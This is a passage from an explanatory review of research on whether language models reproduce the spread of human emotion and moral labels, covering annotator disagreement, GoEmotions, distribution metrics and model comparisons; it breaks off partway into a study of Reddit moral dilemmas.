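# Whether language models can incorporate divergent human perspectives on moral and emotional judgements

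## How do people's moral and emotional labels differ, and how is a model compared with them?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, sort documents and hold a conversation. Companies and researchers use these models to judge whether a comment is angry, whether a post is offensive, or which moral concern an argument rests on. People often answer these questions differently, and in many cases more than one answer is reasonable. A model that returns a single answer may match most people's view without showing that a large minority reads the text differently. Most work on this problem is in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers study whether a model can represent the spread of human judgement, or the judgement of one person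 or group, as well as the most common view.

The data are texts labelled by people called annotators. A text's label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each label. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives an example from GoEmotions, a public dataset of comments with emotion labels. Five annotators labelled the Reddit comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, another only admiration, another only gratitude, and the last approval and desire. The dataset's builders kept any emotion that at least two annotators had chosen, so the final version labels the comment only as approval, which three of the five had not chosen.

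### Why annotators disagree

NLP projects long treated differences like these as noise to remove. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued against this and proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences. "Disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold, but often they can. For example, someone who has waited since September may be excited and relieved at once. Plank reserved "error" for slips, such as a lapse of attention.

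Much of what looks like disagreement is compatible in this way. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, the annotators reviewed and classified their own differences. They had first given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted cases where they accepted the other answer as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They called most of the remaining differences subjective, meaning that they read the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid.

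Annotators sometimes disagree because their instructions are incomplete. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". One annotator marks Berlin as a place and another as an organisation, because nobody told them what to do when a city's name stands for a government. One more line in the guidelines would resolve the disagreement. In other cases, the text doesn't contain enough information. Whether a slur is hateful can depend on who wrote it, and no guideline can supply that. Similarly, the annotators of the comment about September could not see what the writer had been waiting for. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews as well as earlier literature, uses "ambiguity" only for gaps in the instructions and "impossibility" for gaps in the text, while many others use "ambiguity" for both.

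Some differences in labels would remain even with clear instructions and full information, because they don't come from identifiable mistakes. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) describes two annotators who had to name the values behind the argument that a multi-party political system would bring forward fresh ideas. One chose universalism, perhaps because having many parties gives everyone an equal chance. The other chose achievement and personal security, perhaps because more parties would solve problems better.

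People's moral judgements also vary widely. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs online studies of how people think, asked people to rate moral scenarios, and for most scenarios the ratings ranged from perfectly acceptable to maximally immoral. One unusual respondent at each end is enough to produce that range. Stronger evidence of variation is that about eight of 15 moral dimensions were informative about a given person's judgements, and which eight differed from person to person.

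Age, sex, race and politics sometimes help explain how people label a text, but they are a weak guide to any one person's label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgements of toxicity, including how people treat African American English. It also reports that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does, and that for less socially charged tasks, such as sentiment, demographic traits do not consistently explain the labels. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed annotators' characteristics together with the linguistic features of the texts. Much of the variation seemed to come from individual reactions to particular texts, more than from the characteristics or the texts alone.

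Careless labelling is hard to detect from speed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators who labelled tweets for sentiment sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch, yet they took nearly the same time over tweets on which they all agreed as over tweets on which they all differed. Asking annotators to check their work reveals more. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. They then checked their own and one another's explanations. The 500 items still averaged 1.50 different labels each after annotators had reviewed their own work, and 1.28 after their colleagues had reviewed it. Real variation remained, but the original labels had included a fair number of errors. Xu and Jurgens also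 cite a finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four NLP tasks, which limits how well any method could predict their answers.

In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) tried to count the causes of disagreement between annotators. A linguist assigned a main cause to each of 2,574 tweets on which five annotators had disagreed about whether the text was offensive.

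| Main cause of the split | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (beliefs, tolerance of swearing or threats) | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguous wording (sarcasm, metaphor, reported speech) | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | 12 | 0.5% |

"U r going to jail" is one of the subjective cases, because some people read it as a threat and others do not. The proportions need to be read with care, since the tweets concerned politically charged topics (covid-19, American elections and the Black Lives Matter movement) and the builders of the original dataset had already screened out poor workers. There was also no separate category for unclear guidelines. The linguist could not ask the annotators why they disagreed and had to infer the cause from the tweet, and about 40% of the tweets had more than one cause. When a second linguist labelled 200 of them, the two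 agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.59). Still, very few of the disagreements were plain mistakes, which suggests that when the quality of the work has been controlled, most disagreements reflect real differences between annotators or ambiguity in the text.

### What majority voting discards

Most datasets give users one aggregated label per text, which combines several annotators' labels, usually by majority vote. This is sensible when people agree almost completely and a dissenting label is a mistake. Plank's examples are whether a picture contains a bird and what the capital of Italy is.

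Majority voting causes problems when a question has no such answer. Votes of five to none and three to two produce the same label, so anyone who trains or tests a model on the merged file cannot tell settled texts from contested ones. The file also doesn't record who dissented. If the same minority is repeatedly outvoted, its view disappears from the data. The majority is not always better informed either, and Xu and Jurgens note that it may outnumber the experts on complex tasks.

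More sophisticated ways of merging votes have the same problem. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, and that many later ones build on, estimates how often each annotator errs and gives reliable annotators more weight. It assumes that each text *i* has one hidden true label *z*ᵢ, and that annotator *j*'s label depends on *z*ᵢ and on *j*'s own error rates. It then searches for the error rates that make the observed labels most probable. This works well for questions of fact, but when annotators differ in perspective, the method can only treat someone who consistently disagrees as unreliable. Some researchers instead discard the texts that annotators disagree on, but Plank points out that this wastes data and can make the trained model worse.

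GoEmotions trained BERT, a small language model that was standard in 2020, on the merged labels. The model scored 0.46 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Kucharski scored the human annotators against the merged labels in the same way and found that the model beat 87% of them. It was better than most of the people it learned from at predicting the output of the merging rule, which is a different skill from reading emotion as people do.

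### Two datasets

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) contains 58,009 English Reddit comments from before February 2019, each with at most 30 words and punctuation marks in total. Its 82 annotators chose from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Three people labelled each comment, and two more were added if no two of the three shared an emotion, which is why the comment about September has five sets of labels.

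The way GoEmotions was annotated affects what the disagreement in it means. Annotators were asked which emotion the writer expressed, and they could choose several. They saw the comment alone, without its author, its forum or the conversation around it. *Emo Pillars* (2025), which notes the dataset's rather low agreement, cites evidence that more labels fit these comments when context is missing, so annotators would probably disagree somewhat less if they could read the thread. Annotators who felt unsure about any emotion had to choose neutral, so that label covers both comments that seemed unemotional and comments that annotators found unclear. All 82 annotators were native English speakers from India. Demszky and colleagues cite work in which Indian and American English speakers' judgements of emotion largely shared the same dimensions, but two groups can share dimensions and still read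 a given comment differently. GoEmotions therefore records how people within one country differ over American-style internet talk, and its annotators don't represent people in general.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all annotators chose the same emotion on only 13.6% of the texts. They agreed in part on 80.0%, and no two shared any label on 6.3%. Demszky and colleagues use a looser measure and report that at least two annotators shared a label on 94% of comments. The two figures are compatible because the second includes partial agreement, and much of the research concerns the gap between them. Agreement was highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement, and lowest for grief and nervousness. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), the merged version of the dataset keeps only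 texts where two or more people agreed on a label, which removes the most contested comments before a model is given the data.

The moral counterpart is the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, which appeared in 2022. It holds 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums, with labels from at least three trained annotators for each. (Another description, in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), gives 17,886 comments and 27 annotators in all.) The comments deal with American politics, French politics and everyday moral life. The labels come from Moral Foundations Theory, a theory in psychology on which moral judgement draws on several distinct kinds of concern:

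- Care: concern about suffering and harm.
- Equality: concern that everyone should have an equal outcome.
- Proportionality: concern that people should get rewards in proportion to their merit.
- Loyalty: concern for standing by one's own group.
- Authority: concern for legitimate rank, order and tradition.
- Purity: concern about what degrades or contaminates body or spirit.

A further label, thin morality, covers comments that express a moral concern with no clear foundation behind it.

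The corpus also shows how much the final labels depend on the rule for merging annotators' judgements. The Mformer researchers combined equality and proportionality into one class, fairness, and counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it. If one annotator in three sees care in a comment, the comment is labelled as care under this rule but not under a majority vote. A set of merged labels may also reflect a standard that no annotator held.

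In both datasets, annotators interpreted what someone else had written. The GoEmotions annotators labelled the emotion they thought a comment's writer was expressing, not how the comment made them feel. The moral annotators labelled the concern they thought the writer was voicing, not whether the conduct in the comment was wrong. Two annotators can therefore agree or disagree about a moral label whether or not they share the same morals. Clearer Thinking's respondents instead gave their own verdicts. A model might do well at predicting people's interpretations and badly at predicting their verdicts, or the reverse.

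### How researchers get a distribution out of a model

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and by rewarding it for answers that people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reasoning-trained model has also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and it reasons at length before it answers. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) saw a possible conflict, since those problems have one right answer and questions about emotion often have several.

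In-context learning guides a model through its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The user writes instructions into the prompt, sometimes with a few demonstrations, each a text with its label. A prompt without demonstrations is called "zero-shot". Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the task. These examples can carry either merged labels or the proportion of annotators who chose each label. Ni and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned two small models, ModernBERT-large and DeBERTa-V3-large, to predict the proportion of annotators who would say yes, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the predicted and true proportions.

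To compare a model with a distribution of human labels, a researcher needs a distribution from the model too. One way to get it is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. The other is to ask for a stated distribution, the model's direct estimate of what share of people would give each answer. Ni and colleagues tried both, asking ten times for the most likely human label and once for the proportion of annotators who would say yes.

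When a model is sampled repeatedly, how much its answers vary depends on a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible answer *k* a raw score *z*ₖ and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ₖ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Near zero, the model gives its top answer every time. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. If a model choosing between two labels picks "angry" with probability 0.95 at a temperature of 1, it picks it with probability 0.81 at a temperature of 2. Temperature adjusts the odds for every text by the same rule, without using any information about the differences in perception, culture and context that lead people to disagree. Inoshita and colleagues, who collected 40 answers per text from each model (ten at each of four temperatures), say they use this method to estimate the model's own predictions, not to simulate human disagreement.

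### Four meanings of "incorporating perspectives"

A model could take account of divergent views in four ways, whether or not it should. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three of them in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, and success means something different for each.

Under Overton pluralism, a model should present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinion that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question *x*, the window *W*(*x*) is the set of all reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. For the September comment, the model would say that the writer may be relieved, excited, grateful or simply approving. Somebody has to decide which answers the window includes,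 and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window gives false balance to views with little support.

With steerable pluralism, the user names a perspective and the model answers faithfully from it. If the user describes a quarrel between brothers and asks the model to judge it as someone who puts loyalty first, the answer should follow from loyalty. A change in the answer is not enough, because a model given a description of a group can fall back on a stereotype, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) stress in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field up to October 2026. Sorensen and colleagues see the same risk when the description is too broad, and add that developers must decide which perspectives a model should refuse to adopt.

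Distributional pluralism is a matter of proportions: the model gives each answer as often as a named population does. In the notation of Wu and Bodhwani,

P_M(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ P_H(*y* | *x*, *g*),

where the left side is the model's probability of answer *y* to question *x* and the right side is the share of people in group *g* who give that answer. This suits someone who wants to pilot a survey. It fits a general chatbot less well, because nobody has settled which population the chatbot should match, and because an accurate copy repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. The definition also has an odd consequence. If 60% of people call a text angry, the model should call it angry to six users in ten and something else to the rest. A model that tells every user "about 60% of people would call this angry" fails the letter of the definition and is arguably more use. Much of the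 evidence on stated distributions concerns that second ability.

The remaining meaning is predicting how one particular person would label a text. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as related to pluralism but not a form of it. The two abilities are separate, since a model can predict a 60 to 40 split exactly and still be wrong about four people in ten if it can't predict who chose which label. A model that predicts one user's labels perfectly may also be unable to predict anyone else's.

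### Measures of agreement

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is angry, *p* is the share of annotators who say yes and *q* is the share the model gives. The studies use five quantities.

Majority-label F1 reduces the human labels and the model's answers to a single answer each, which is yes if the share of yeses is above one half. Precision is the fraction of the model's yeses that match the human majority, and recall is the fraction of the majority's yeses that the model also gives. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

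The mean absolute gap is the average of |*p* − *q*| over all texts. Smaller is better.

Variance correlation is the correlation, across many texts, between the variance of the human labels and the model's variance. The human variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when people split evenly. The model's variance is *q*(1 − *q*). The correlation is high when the model is less certain on the texts that divide people.

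When there are more than two labels, entropy replaces variance as the measure of disagreement. Entropy in bits is H = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of ticks that label *k* received. It is 0 when all the ticks go to one label and grows as they spread out. The September comment drew eight ticks, two for approval and one each for six other emotions. The shares are therefore 0.25 for approval and 0.125 for each of the others, which gives an entropy of 2.75 bits.

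Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between two whole distributions. Let *m* be the average of the human distribution P and the model's distribution Q. Then

JSD = ½ D(P‖*m*) + ½ D(Q‖*m*), where D(P‖*m*) = Σ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ).

With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no label in common.

Suppose three of five people label a text "angry", so that *p* = 0.6, and the model gives 0.95. The model matches the majority label, so the text counts as a success on F1, which does not reflect the differences that the other measures capture. The two probabilities differ by 0.35. The human variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, close to the maximum, and the model's is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the model is nearly certain about a text on which people are almost evenly split. For the divergence, the average distribution is 0.775 angry and 0.225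 not angry. The human distribution lies 0.110 bits from this average and the model's 0.171, and the divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.14 bits.

The other measures have blind spots of their own. If 20% of people say yes and the model says 80%, the two variances are identical, and yet the model has the answer backwards. Ni and colleagues constructed cases with two texts each to show how the scores come apart:

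| Human shares | Model shares | Mean absolute gap | Variance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30 | +1 |
| 0.33, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.07 | −1 |
| 0.33, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.40 | 0.09 | +1 |

These are toy cases, because a correlation across only two texts is nearly always +1 or −1, but the same point applies to large samples. In the top row, the model correctly ranks which text is more divisive but badly underestimates how many people say yes to either. In the middle row, its estimates are close for both texts but in the wrong order. For sending contested texts to a human reviewer, the predictions in the bottom row are more useful than those in the middle row, even though the bottom row has the larger gap.

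Low divergence can also make a model look better than it is. Of the four zero-shot models that Inoshita and colleagues tested in 2026, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had the lowest divergence from people on GoEmotions. They attributed this to its moderate lean towards "neutral", which helped it avoid large errors but did not make it follow the human pattern any more faithfully.

All these measures treat the share of annotators who chose a label as the truth, but with three or five annotators it is a rough estimate. If 80% of a large population would call a text angry, only three members of a panel of five will do so about one time in five. A gap of 0.2 between the model and the panel on a single text may therefore be due to chance. A gap of 0.35 is harder to attribute to chance, since if 95% of the population would call the text angry, three or fewer of the five annotators would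 do so only about 2% of the time. Averaging over thousands of texts reduces the effect of chance but does not remove it, so even a perfect model would show some gap.

To guard against stray votes, Ni and colleagues kept only texts with more than three annotations, and for their most divided set they required at least two people to dissent from the majority. The first filter probably makes a random sample from GoEmotions harder than the dataset as a whole. If the fourth and fifth annotators joined only when the first three chose no emotion in common, the filter kept only texts that the first three disagreed on.

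An average over people can hide as much as a majority vote does. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these percentages correctly predicts that half of all people choose A, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

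## Do models match the spread of human emotion labels?

Language models given only instructions match the spread of human emotion labels poorly. The most detailed evidence comes from Inoshita and colleagues, who compared four models with the annotators of GoEmotions and a second dataset in April 2026. They tested two small commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), and two open models with about eight billion weights each, Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) and Qwen3-8B. None was its developer's strongest model, so it is still unknown how the largest models would do.

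The researchers took 2,000 GoEmotions comments: 500 on which all annotators had chosen the same emotion, 1,000 on which they had partly agreed, and 500 on which no two had shared a label. Unanimous and completely split comments are much more common in this sample than in the full dataset. Each model answered 40 times per comment, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and could list several emotions in one answer. The researchers used the share of answers that named each emotion as the model's distribution. For comparison, they took the output probabilities of an existing version of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

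The table gives the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence from the annotators, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column is the rank correlation between human and model entropy, which is high if the model's answers spread out most on the comments that divide people most.

| Model | All comments | Annotators unanimous | Partial agreement | No shared label | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
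| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.448 | 0.566 | 0.654 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.537 | 0.584 | 0.644 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.466 | 0.567 | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.10 | – | – | 0.471 |

All the models diverged most where the annotators disagreed most. Some of this increase in divergence is unavoidable with small panels. If a population spread its choices evenly over ten emotions and five annotators picked five different ones, a model that gave the population's exact distribution would still have a divergence of 0.31 from the panel. But small panels can't explain the divergences on unanimous comments, which were 0.31 to 0.56 for the four models and only 0.10 for RoBERTa.

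Small panels also weaken the entropy correlation. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026), a follow-up from August, notes that GoEmotions averages only 3.41 annotators per comment, and that entropy measured on so few people comes out too low. The shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of labels actually used for the comment and n is the number of annotators. With five labels and three annotators, that is almost one bit. But RoBERTa's correlation was 0.471 on the same noisy labels, so noise alone does not explain why the other models reached only about 0.2.

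RoBERTa's lead may be somewhat inflated, because it may have trained on some of the comments it was tested on. The official training file contains 80% of the usable comments, and Inoshita and colleagues do not report removing them from their sample. In the follow-up, Inoshita tested the same classifier only on official test comments to prevent this overlap. The overlap does not affect the completely split comments, because the training file leaves them out.

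The follow-up also estimated how much of RoBERTa's error no model could avoid when predicting the label of a randomly chosen annotator, with the emotions grouped into broader classes. Disagreement among the annotators accounted for at least about 33% of the errors by a cautious estimate, and close to 100% by other estimates, so it is not yet clear from these data whether small fine-tuned models can still improve. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model given eight demonstrations in its prompt, was clearly further from the limit, with an error rate of 53% compared with 39% for RoBERTa.

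### Longer lists of emotions

Part of the gap probably comes from how many emotions the models list per comment, rather than how they judge emotion. For each of the 28 labels, Inoshita and colleagues report how much more often a model listed it than people did. These differences add up to about 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1 for Qwen3-8B. This suggests that the first three models listed, on average, roughly 0.5 to 1 more emotions per comment than the annotators did.

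Differences in the instructions may explain the mismatch. GoEmotions annotators had to choose only emotions they were reasonably confident about, and neutral if they were unsure. The prompt told the models to select all emotions that apply, and neutral only if the comment expressed no specific emotion. The three models with long lists chose disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, and chose neutral less often. Qwen3-8B chose neutral 16 points more often than people did. This preference for neutral and its shorter lists probably both contributed to its low divergence.

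Extra labels strongly affect the scores. Suppose every annotator chose gratitude and a model answers "gratitude, joy" all 40 times. The model's distribution is then half gratitude and half joy, which gives a divergence of 0.31 and an entropy of one bit. The model appears uncertain, although it included the annotators' label and gave the same answer every time.

The shares of human labels have the same problem. They are identical whether every annotator ticks both joy and relief, or half tick only joy and half tick only relief. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) shows that GoEmotions annotators differ in how they use the labels. About half of the 76 annotators compared averaged within roughly 0.1 labels of their colleagues on the same comments, but one averaged almost two labels more. Annotators also differed in which neighbouring emotions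 they ticked together, such as anger and annoyance, even after the researchers accounted for how many labels each person generally used. The shares don't show any of these differences, so a model could match them exactly without reproducing how any annotator labels comments.

### Why a model's probabilities are so concentrated

Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found, in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, that reading the probabilities a model assigns to each emotion before it writes anything, instead of sampling its answers, does not give a human-like distribution either. They tested Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion weights, with ten demonstrations in the prompt, on several datasets, including GoEmotions with its emotions pooled into seven.

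A language model writes a list of emotion labels one at a time. Its probabilities at each step must sum to one, so if it gives joy 0.95, only 0.05 is left for all the other labels, even when the comment also expresses surprise. Once the model has written "joy", it computes new probabilities that depend on that word, and the probability of surprise can jump from near zero to near one. Ma and colleagues found that, at step after step, one label took almost all the probability.

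If a model's first set of probabilities ranked all the emotions that fit, the second most probable emotion would usually be the next one listed. On GoEmotions, when models gave more than one label, they skipped that emotion 22% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. Once skipped, it almost never appeared later. Models also gave several labels more often when more of the demonstrations did.

Scale and fine-tuning made the probabilities more concentrated. On a set of tweets with 11 possible emotions, the top label in the 8-billion-parameter base model (before post-training) most often had a probability around 0.4. In the 70-billion-parameter assistant version, the top probabilities clustered much closer to 1. Larger models ordered the labels better. The label with the second-highest probability came next about 65% of the time in the 70-billion assistant, compared with about 50% in the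 8-billion assistant. A bigger model may therefore be better at identifying which emotions fit but worse at estimating how many people would choose each.

One remedy is to give each emotion the highest probability it reached at any step as the model wrote its list. This requires no extra computation. On GoEmotions, it reduced the gap between the probability the 70-billion-parameter assistant gave each emotion and the share of annotators who chose it, summed over the seven emotions, from 1.31 for the plain answers to 1.27. BERT, fine-tuned on the dataset, had a gap of 0.63. These experiments cover only Llama models, but as in the RoBERTa comparison, a much smaller model trained on the task matched people more closely.

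### Whether repeated answers can stand for different people

The main objection to repeated sampling is that 40 answers from one model are not like answers from 40 people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate a person's ability, on a scale of 1 to 5, from sentences containing "even" or "only". People rated the "only" sentences 4.31 on average, while the model rated them 5 in all 20 runs of each prompt at a temperature of 1. Its answers stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2 on a subset of the sentences. Brousse and Radpour conclude that variation between runs is noise around one fixed judgement, not the real differences in interpretation found between people.

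Inoshita and colleagues accept the distinction and reply that they estimate only the model's own distribution. They also report results for each temperature separately. Higher temperatures brought every model's distribution closer to people's. The divergence fell from 0.547 at a temperature of 0 to 0.454 at 1 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Answers barely vary at a temperature of 0, so a model's entropy at that setting must come mostly from listing several emotions at once. The correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's entropy and human entropy was 0.216 at a temperature of 0 and 0.209 at a temperature of 1, so random variation between its answers added no information about which comments divide people. Random variation did help the open models. Qwen3-8B's correlation, for example, rose from 0.114 to 0.210.

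The reply is fair, but the experiment shows only that these models' answers do not vary as people's do. The models may still have information about disagreement, and Ni and colleagues found that asking a model for the proportions directly usually works better than sampling.

Disagreement between different models may be more informative than repeated answers from one. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer yes-or-no questions about texts from 14 political science studies, and independently labelled the same texts themselves. The models disagreed more on the texts that also divided the researchers. However, these were political texts with written coding rules. Making an unclear rule more precise raised agreement among people and between people and models, so much of the shared disagreement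 came from ambiguity in the texts or the rules. A panel of models that detects ambiguity may still miss differences in how people feel about a text.

### Emotions with obvious words

The models matched people's labels much more closely for some emotions than for others. For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues calculated the correlation across comments between how often people chose it and how often a model did. Depending on the model, the correlation was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude and 0.51 to 0.66 for love, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization.

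People who express gratitude usually write "thanks", and a model can pick that up from the word alone. Approval and realization depend more on what the writer is responding to. To test this explanation, the researchers gave each emotion a lexical transparency score, which is the average of two measures after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1:

- Embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The measure is how close the embedding of the emotion's name is to the average embedding of comments with that label.
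- Lexicon coverage. This is the share of comments with that label that contain at least one word listed for the emotion in the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a dictionary of words and the emotions people associate with them.

Across the 28 labels, the transparency score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with how well the models matched people, which leaves most of the differences between emotions unexplained. The human–model correlation averaged 0.47 for the five most transparent labels (love, gratitude, remorse, joy and sadness) and 0.19 for the five least transparent (neutral, realization, approval, relief and disapproval). Lexicon coverage alone was not a statistically significant predictor, so the result does not depend simply on counting emotion words.

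Demszky and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020 with BERT, an earlier model, which did best on gratitude, amusement and love. They also found that emotions with distinctive words tend to have the highest agreement among annotators. Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.75 for gratitude and 0.56 for love, but only 0.19 for approval and 0.16 for realization. When people agree so little, the share of people choosing each label is noisy and no model can track it closely. Some of the apparent failure to understand approval is therefore probably due to limits in the data. These limits probably don't explain all of it, since approval ranks fairly high on their other measure of agreement, a correlation between each annotator and the rest.

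### Ratings instead of categories

The second dataset, *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2017), contains about 10,000 English sentences from news, fiction, blogs, letters and other sources. Instead of naming emotions, annotators used five-point scales for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (how much control a person has over the situation). Five people rated each sentence for the writer's emotion and five for the reader's. The second group had to judge what an average reader would feel, not what they felt themselves, which probably reduced personal differences. Inoshita and colleagues instead asked the models how the text "makes you feel as a reader".

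The table shows how well the models' ratings followed the average human ratings across 2,000 sentences, again with 40 answers per sentence. Error is the mean absolute difference in scale points, and the other columns are correlations.

| Model | Error | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
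| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Qwen3-8B had the smallest error and the weakest correlations on all three scales. Its ratings stayed close to the middle, with standard deviations across sentences of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for the human ratings. Ratings near the middle avoid large errors but don't distinguish between sentences. The model's lean towards neutral had a similar effect on GoEmotions.

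Models predicted valence best, which Inoshita and colleagues see as the same pattern as in GoEmotions, because words show pleasantness more directly than excitement or control. Human raters also agreed most on valence. In the reader ratings, Buechel and Hahn report an average correlation between one rater and the group of 0.74 for valence, 0.60 for arousal and 0.57 for dominance. The models' correlations fell much more steeply, so human disagreement explains only part of the models' difficulty. But the models' correlations are with average ratings, and a model could predict every average correctly without indicating how much the raters disagreed. EmoBank therefore supports the finding about which emotions are hard more than the finding about uncertainty.

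### Correcting the distributions afterwards

A statistical correction can remove some of a model's systematic errors without changing the model. Inoshita and colleagues tried three methods on GoEmotions, fitting each on four fifths of the comments and testing it on the remaining fifth, then repeating this with each fifth held out in turn. Temperature scaling uses one fitted number to make all of a model's distributions flatter or sharper. Bias correction subtracts the model's average excess for each emotion, so if a model overuses the disapproval label, the correction lowers its disapproval share on every comment. Isotonic regression learns a separate conversion from model share to human share for each emotion, with the only restriction that a higher model share can never convert to a lower human share. If people chose disapproval 30% of the time on comments where it made up 80% of the model's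 answers, the method would convert 80% to about 30%.

| Mean divergence | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three of the models and improved their predictions for 62% to 64% of comments. Both isotonic regression and bias correction made Qwen3-8B worse, which the researchers attribute to that model having fewer systematic biases to remove. The lowest corrected divergence, 0.449, is still far above RoBERTa's 0.299. The corrections can adjust how often a model names an emotion but can't supply the missing information about which comments people would read differently.

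Inoshita and colleagues conclude that training on the dataset, rather than a larger model or a better prompt, closes the gap. Their experiment supports the claim about training better than the claim about model size and prompts, since they tested no large models and only one prompt per dataset. Their practical advice is better supported. They recommend human checks on a model's labels for any emotion where the correlation with people's labels is below 0.3. By that rule, GPT-5.4-mini would need checking on 16 of the 28 GoEmotions labels.

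## Do models match the spread of human moral judgements?

Models match human moral verdicts well when nearly everyone agrees and poorly when people are divided. The main evidence comes from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models with people who had judged the same everyday dilemmas. These people gave their own verdicts on someone's conduct, whereas the GoEmotions annotators interpreted what a writer was feeling.

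The dilemmas come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe something they did, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and a reason. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024. Models tend to favour the narrator and may have memorised forum discussions, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral summary. They asked it three times whether each summary still resembled the forum's posts, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma.

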